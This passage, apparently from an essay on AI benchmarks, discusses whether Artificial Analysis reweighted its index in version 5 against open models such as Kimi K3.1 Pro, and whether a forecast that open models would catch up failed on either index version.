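The other view, that Artificial Analysis changed the target, is partly right. Open developers had nearly caught up on one mix of tasks, and the firm then gave more weight to science and difficult academic questions, where those developers were weaker. Lambert had expected followers to struggle with such a shift. But Artificial Analysis had announced version 5 by early September, before Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't have designed the revision in response to that model's scores. It may have been responding to Kimi K3, which had come within three points in July, but its stated reason, that the old tests had become too easy and too open to gaming, is more plausible.

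Kimi was already weak in science before October, but version 4.3 gave science little weight. The new figure is therefore more useful to a customer choosing a model for research. The old index is a fairer test of Dborin's extrapolation, since he could not have known what version 5 would contain. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three points short on version 4.3, and in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored seven points higher than Opus 5.5 on the new version. No open model had matched it by 3 December, so the forecast would almost certainly have failed on the old index too.
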